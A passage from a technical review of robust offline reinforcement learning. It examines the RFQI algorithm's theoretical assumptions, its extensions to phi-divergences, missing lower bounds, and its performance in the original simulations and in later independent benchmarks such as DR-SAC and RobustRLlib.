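With this double pessimism, the error again shrinks with the square root of the sample size, here the number of trajectories, and the data need to cover only the optimal robust policy. But they must cover what that policy does under the perturbed models as well as under $P^\circ$. With a total variation set and no fail state, a perturbed model can send the agent to any state, so this condition can also be hard to meet. The method is also harder to run than RFQI, because its general form requires solving a nested optimization over policies and models, whereas RFQI consists of two regressions.

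*Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2023), by the group that developed RFQI, requires the data to cover only the optimal policy, but it solves a different problem. It estimates the transition model from the data, puts an uncertainty set around the estimate and applies the robust Bellman operator. The goal is a high value in the nominal environment, and the uncertainty set serves only as protection against thin data. The results are also limited to tabular problems and linear function approximation. The paper shows that robust updates can compensate for partial coverage, but it does not relax the coverage assumption for the problem that RFQI addresses.

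There is also a limit to how far anyone can relax it. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, study ordinary offline learning with a class $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the optimal Q-function and is closed under the Bellman operator. They construct a family of problems in which the data cover the optimal policy well and $\mathcal{F}$ has only four members. Any algorithm still needs at least of the order of

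$$\frac1\varepsilon\min\Big\{\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|},\frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

records, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions. This grows without limit as the states multiply and $\Delta$ shrinks. The learner can narrow down the value function but still cannot tell which policy is safe. Ordinary offline learning is the limiting case of the robust problem at $\rho=0$, so a version of Theorem 1 with single-policy coverage would need some further condition, at least for small radii.

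### What the function classes must represent

Robust completeness requires that for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$, some function in $\mathcal{F}$ approximates the robust update $Tf$ with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon_c$. This is stronger than requiring $\mathcal{F}$ to contain a good approximation of $Q^*$. Adding functions to $\mathcal{F}$ can increase $\varepsilon_c$, because $\mathcal{F}$ must also approximate the robust update of each new function.

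The condition is harder to meet than its non-robust counterpart. If the nominal transition probabilities are linear in a set of features, the ordinary update of any function is linear in them too. The robust update averages only the worst outcomes, which is not a linear operation. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, note that common function classes are not closed under robust Bellman operators, and that a robust value function may have no simple approximation even when the nominal one does.

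The proof of Theorem 1 also seems to need more than the stated assumption. Let $T_gf$ be the update obtained by using a given $g$ in place of the best $\eta$. The regression in each round fits $T_gf$ for the learned $g$, and the lemma that bounds its error assumes that $\mathcal{F}$ can nearly represent $T_gf$ for every $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$. The stated assumption covers only $Tf$, which corresponds to the best $g$. This too is a reading of the proof, but a later paper, *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, 2024), supports it by stating the assumption for every $g$.

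Under the stronger version, a richer $\mathcal{G}$ lowers $\varepsilon_{dual}$ but contains more irregular functions, whose updates $\mathcal{F}$ must represent. The original assumption probably suffices for a weaker theorem, because $T_gf$ is close to $Tf$ for the learned $g$ and one can add the distance between them to the regression error. The resulting bound shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$.

The remaining assumption, dual realizability, is milder. It requires that the best $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$ have a loss within $\varepsilon_{dual}$ of the lowest achievable loss. The ideal $g$ is a quantile and can jump from one state to another, which a smooth network cannot reproduce. Because the condition concerns the loss and not $g$ itself, smoothing over these jumps raises the loss only slightly. In the earlier example, with next states worth 10, 6 and 2 at probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, every $\eta$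 between 6 and 10 gives the same loss when $\rho=0.5$. A slight change in the probabilities moves the best $\eta$ to one end of this range or the other, but a network that outputs 8 in both cases is still nearly optimal.

### Beyond total variation

Panaganti and colleagues name the restriction to total variation as a limitation of RFQI. The 2024 paper with Wierman and Mazumdar removes it for a whole family of distances, the φ-divergences, which includes total variation and the KL divergence. It does so by changing the objective. There is no longer a radius. The worst-case model can be at any distance from $P^\circ$, but each departure adds a penalty to the value that the adversary is trying to minimize:

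$$(TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[\max_bQ(s',b)\big]+\lambda D_\varphi(p,P^\circ_{s,a})\Big\}.$$

A small $\lambda$ puts little penalty on large departures, so it corresponds to a large radius. The dual again has one unknown number and a plain average under $P^\circ$, even for KL, so the same two regressions work.

The paper describes the penalized problem as an equivalent form of the original, but Ghosh and colleagues say that the two "differ fundamentally". For a single state-action pair and a fixed value function, a suitable $\lambda$ reproduces the effect of a given radius. But the suitable $\lambda$ differs from pair to pair, so using one $\lambda$ for the whole problem amounts to using a different radius for each pair. The penalized value still gives a guarantee for any particular environment, but it weakens in proportion to the environment's distance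 from $P^\circ$.

For total variation, the paper's loss is the average of $(g-V(s'))_+-g$, with $g$ between 0 and $\lambda$. This equals the average of $-\min(g,V(s'))$, so $g=\lambda$ always minimizes the loss and $g$ does not have to be learned. The robust update becomes an ordinary one in which every next-state value above $\lambda$ counts as $\lambda$. With $\lambda=5$, the next states worth 10, 6 and 2 count as 5, 5 and 2, and their mean is 4.4. The paper does not state this simplification, but it follows from its equations. RFQI's fixed radius, by contrast, shortens the horizon and gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

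The greater generality also requires broader data coverage. For most divergences, the data must cover every policy under the perturbed models as well as under the nominal model. For total variation with a fail state, nominal coverage is still enough. In a second algorithm, the learner can also interact with the nominal environment, so the recorded data need to cover only the optimal robust policy in that environment.

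Ghosh and colleagues keep the fixed radius and learn two dual functions instead of one. The second dual variable removes the logarithm that made the KL divergence hard to handle with a single variable, leaving a plain average under $P^\circ$. Their algorithm learns online, by interacting with the nominal environment, so their work does not settle what is possible with a fixed dataset.

### The missing lower bound

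An upper bound shows that a certain number of records is enough. Only a lower bound can show that no algorithm could manage with fewer, and Panaganti and colleagues left finding one to future work. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the entry for general function classes is still empty. They do list lower bounds for online learning in simpler cases. For tables with total variation sets, episodes of $H$ steps and accuracy $\varepsilon$, the number of samples must be at least of the order of

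$$\frac{H^3\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For linear models, the lower bound contains the square of $\min\{H,1/\rho\}$. In both cases, a larger radius makes learning easier because it shortens the effective horizon. The dependence on $1/\rho$ is capped at $H$, which is further evidence that robustness does not inherently require the unlimited growth in RFQI's bound.

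For the same accuracy, RFQI's sample count grows as $H^6$, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the horizon, while the tabular lower bound grows no faster than $H^4$. This comparison is rough because the two settings differ in how the learner gets its data and what it must represent. Without a lower bound for offline learning with general function classes, nobody can say how much of the difference a better proof or algorithm would remove.

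## How RFQI performed in simulation and in later independent tests

Panaganti and colleagues tested a program that differs from the algorithm in their theorem. With continuous motor commands, a program cannot compare every possible action to find the best one, and a neural network's estimates are unreliable for actions that are not in the data. The team dealt with both problems by building RFQI on Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), an existing offline method that considers only actions close to those in the data.

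### The neural-network version

BCQ trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate samples resembling its training data. Given a state, the autoencoder generates several actions that the policy that recorded the data might have taken. A second network adjusts each action within a fixed limit, and BCQ picks the one with the highest Q-value. To counteract overestimation, BCQ trains two Q-networks and, when computing next-state values, weights the lower estimate by 0.75 and the higher by 0.25.

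RFQI adds a network for the dual variable function $g$, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The Q-networks have layers of 400 and 300 units. Each of the 500,000 training rounds draws 1,000 records, fits $g$ to them, computes the robust target and updates the Q-networks. RFQI differs from BCQ only in the fitting of $g$ and the target. The "FQI" in the experiments uses the same architecture with the ordinary target, so comparing it with RFQI isolates the effect of the robust update.

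BCQ seldom proposes actions that are rare in the data, so it also gives the practical version of RFQI a safeguard against sparse data that the exact algorithm lacks. However, Theorem 1 does not cover the practical version, which maximizes over a sample of proposed actions and takes gradient steps instead of solving each regression.

The additional network makes training much slower. Cui and colleagues, who developed DR-SAC, ran the published RFQI code on three tasks and measured these training times in minutes:

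| Task | FQI | RFQI | DR-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 | 93 | 4 |
| LunarLander | 17 | 238 | 36 |
| Reacher | 14 | 159 | 32 |

By default, RFQI takes 1,000 gradient steps to fit $g$ in every round, while DR-SAC takes 5 for its own dual function. When Cui and colleagues cut RFQI to 5 steps on LunarLander, training took only 12 minutes, but the policy became much worse even in the unperturbed environment. They attribute the slow convergence to the structure of RFQI's loss. For a single record, the slope of that loss is $\rho$ if $g$ is too high and $-(1-\rho)$ if it is too low, however large the error. With a squared error, the slope shrinks near the minimum, so the gradient steps get smaller too. This difference may partly explain the slow convergence.

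### The 2022 experiments

Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI in simulation on CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and on the robots Hopper and Half-Cheetah. They trained each policy on data from one environment and measured its reward in altered versions of that environment. They did not test on a physical robot.

For CartPole, they trained a policy online and recorded 100,000 steps while replacing 30% of its actions with random ones. For Hopper, they made a "mixed" dataset of a million steps in a similar way, but trained the recording policy with a motor range of −0.85 to 0.85 instead of the standard −1 to 1 to get more varied observations. They don't specify which range applied during the recording. If it was the narrower one, the nominal model in this experiment is not the standard Hopper. For further tests on Hopper and all tests on Half-Cheetah, they used "medium" datasets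 from D4RL, a public collection of benchmark data. Each contains a million steps from a partly trained policy.

On CartPole, if each action had a 40% chance of perturbation, RFQI scored 75% above FQI. It did about as well as a "soft-robust" method, which trains online in several versions of the environment and thus has access to data that RFQI does not. On Hopper, the soft-robust method did so poorly that Panaganti and colleagues left it out of most comparisons. TD3, a non-robust online algorithm, did well on Hopper near the nominal settings but fell off faster than RFQI as the changes grew. The paper gives these approximate rewards for the two offline methods:

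| Robot and data | Change in the test | RFQI | FQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed | foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 3,200 | 1,400 |
| Hopper, D4RL | joint damping changed by 30% | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| Half-Cheetah, D4RL | joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 5,500 | 4,300 |

In the damping test, RFQI's reward was almost the same as without any change.

Two details of the experiments make these gaps hard to interpret. Panaganti and colleagues chose $\rho$ by a grid search from 0.2 to 0.6 and found 0.5 best for CartPole and Hopper and 0.3 for Half-Cheetah, but they do not say how they judged which value was best. If they used rewards in the altered environments, RFQI had an advantage over FQI, which has no $\rho$ to tune, and someone with only a fixed dataset could not choose $\rho$ that way. They also describe each curve as an average over 20 seeded runs in the main text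 but over 20 episodes in the appendix. If these were test episodes of one trained policy, the results do not show how much performance varies between training runs. The shaded bands extend only half a standard deviation to either side.

With the D4RL data, RFQI did no better than FQI when Panaganti and colleagues changed Hopper's motor range or thigh-joint stiffness, or Half-Cheetah's joint damping or joint friction. They suggest that robustness depends on the available data, and that some changes make the problem very hard if the data are not representative of the changed parameter. The results for Hopper's motor range fit this explanation. RFQI did outperform FQI when that range changed with the mixed data, which came from a policy trained with a narrower range.

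A later experiment on BCQ also suggests that robustness depends on the training data. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) simulated motor faults by scaling each joint's torque by a factor held constant during each episode. They did not test RFQI. On Half-Cheetah, a BCQ policy trained on expert data earned 11,414 without faults and 8,036 with random faults of up to 30%. Under the most harmful faults that a search algorithm found within the same limit, the reward fell to 244. A BCQ policy trained on the medium data earned only 5,504 without faults but still earned 3,462 under the worst ones. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the difference to the medium data's broader coverage of states and actions. Adding perturbed actions to the expert data brought no clear improvement, because they had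 altered the recorded actions without recording the outcomes of the altered actions, so the policy could not learn how to compensate.

### Which changes the uncertainty set contains

RFQI's guarantee applies to models within total variation distance $\rho$ of the nominal one. Most of the changes in the 2022 experiments produce models outside this set. The paper does not discuss this, but it follows from the definition of the distance.

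In a deterministic simulator, a state and an action lead to exactly one next state. If a joint is bent and its stiffness changes slightly, the same action leads to a slightly different next state. The nominal model gives the first state probability 1 and the altered model gives it probability 0, so the total variation distance is

$$\tfrac12\big(|1-0|+|0-1|\big)=1.$$

This holds for any change in stiffness, however small, because total variation does not measure how far apart two states are. The altered model is therefore outside every uncertainty set with $\rho$ below 1. The same argument applies to changes in gravity, damping, friction and pole length, and to the constant torque faults in Ayabe and colleagues' experiment.

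Replacing 40% of the actions with random ones shifts the transition model by at most 0.4 in total variation, which is within the radius of 0.5 used for CartPole. The guarantee therefore covers the CartPole test with random actions but not the tests with altered stiffness, where RFQI's advantage is only an empirical finding.

Even where the guarantee applies, it is weak at this radius. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.5$, the worst model ends the episode with probability 0.5 at every step, so a policy that would balance the pole forever has a robust value of $1/(1-0.495)\approx1.980$. A policy that drops the pole after ten steps has a robust value of 1.978. In the nominal environment, their discounted rewards are 100 and about 9.6. The robust criterion ranks the two policies correctly, but the margin is so small that a slight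 estimation error could reverse the order.

The uncertainty set can include some physical changes when the system is noisy. Suppose the next state is normally distributed and a stiffer joint shifts its mean by one standard deviation. The original and shifted distributions then overlap, and their total variation distance is about 0.38. The guarantee could therefore apply to small changes in a noisy physical system, even though it excludes the same changes in a deterministic simulator. The uncertainty set could instead use a distance that depends on how far probability has to move, such as the Wasserstein distance. A small shift in the next state would then count as a small change, but RFQI's dual formula would no longer apply.

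### Results from other groups

Other groups have found RFQI less reliable than the 2022 results suggest. Cui and colleagues compared it with DR-SAC on datasets of a million steps, recorded from trained policies with 30% to 50% random actions. On Pendulum and Half-Cheetah, RFQI did so poorly in the unperturbed environment that Cui and colleagues left it out of the robustness comparisons.

FQI failed on the same two tasks, so the robust update cannot be the only cause of RFQI's failures. Cui and colleagues suspect that BCQ, which both methods use, is poorly suited to data with many random actions because it keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. This could explain why RFQI did well on Half-Cheetah in 2022, when the D4RL data came from a policy without added random actions, but not why it did well on Hopper, whose mixed dataset also contained 30% random actions. Pendulum poses a further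 problem because its rewards are never positive. A fail state with value 0 would therefore be the best possible state, but RFQI's theory requires it to be the worst.

RFQI reached the maximum reward of 500 on the unperturbed CartPole task. When Cui and colleagues randomly replaced some actions with random ones, DR-SAC consistently did better than RFQI, especially when the chance of replacement was below 50%. RFQI's guarantee covers this kind of change. On LunarLander, where a craft must use its engines to land, DR-SAC earned a reward of 240 after a 20% change in engine power, while RFQI and the other methods earned less than 180. In a LunarLander test with wind, RFQI did worse than FQI. In some other tests, RFQI was about as robust as DR-SAC.

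But the comparison may be unfair to RFQI. Cui and colleagues tuned the radius of DR-SAC's uncertainty set for each task, then used the same number as RFQI's $\rho$, even though DR-SAC measures distance by KL divergence and RFQI by total variation. On CartPole, this gave RFQI a $\rho$ of 0.75, outside the range its developers had searched. A KL set of radius 0.75 contains no distribution at a total variation distance above about 0.61, so RFQI had to guard against larger changes than DR-SAC. RFQI's discount factor for deterministic transitions was also only about 0.25.

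The broadest test so far is *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a library and benchmark. Its main comparison covers 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms, some of which learn online and others from fixed data. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times and tested the resulting policies under 220 altered conditions, sorted into four levels of severity. For Hopper, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. On Hopper and three other tasks, a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert one. The remaining tasks use other reference points.

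Chen and colleagues tested the final policy from every method except RFQI, for which they followed the original code and tested the best policy from the training run. If that policy was chosen using test episodes in the simulator, the choice relied on information that a purely offline learner would not have.

Chen and colleagues report RFQI's scores only in charts, but their group averages allow a rough estimate. Three of the robust offline methods use generative models and build on IQL, a standard offline algorithm. These three methods scored 9.8 points above the average of the six standard algorithms and 2.5 points above IQL, so IQL was 7.3 points above that average.

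RFQI belongs to another group of three methods, which scored only 2.9 points above the standard average. A second method in the group, a variant of IQL, scored 3.8 points above IQL itself. If all the averages weight the tasks in the same way, these figures mean that RFQI and the third method, RORL, scored about 8.5 points below IQL on average. Chen and colleagues call RORL their strongest robust offline method, so RFQI probably accounts for most of the shortfall.

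The benchmark does not show whether RFQI's results come from its robust update or from the underlying BCQ architecture, because it includes neither FQI nor BCQ. Chen and colleagues therefore left RFQI out when they compared robust methods with their base algorithms. In that comparison, the average gains for the three groups of offline methods were 3.8, 2.5 and −0.1 points, and only the first was clearly above zero. The two groups of online methods gained 5.5 and 6.6 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets contain too little experience of the altered conditions, and that the conservative updates common in offline learning may also limit the gains.

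With online and offline methods combined, the robust algorithms outscored the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level of change and by 5.1 points, their smallest lead, at the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.
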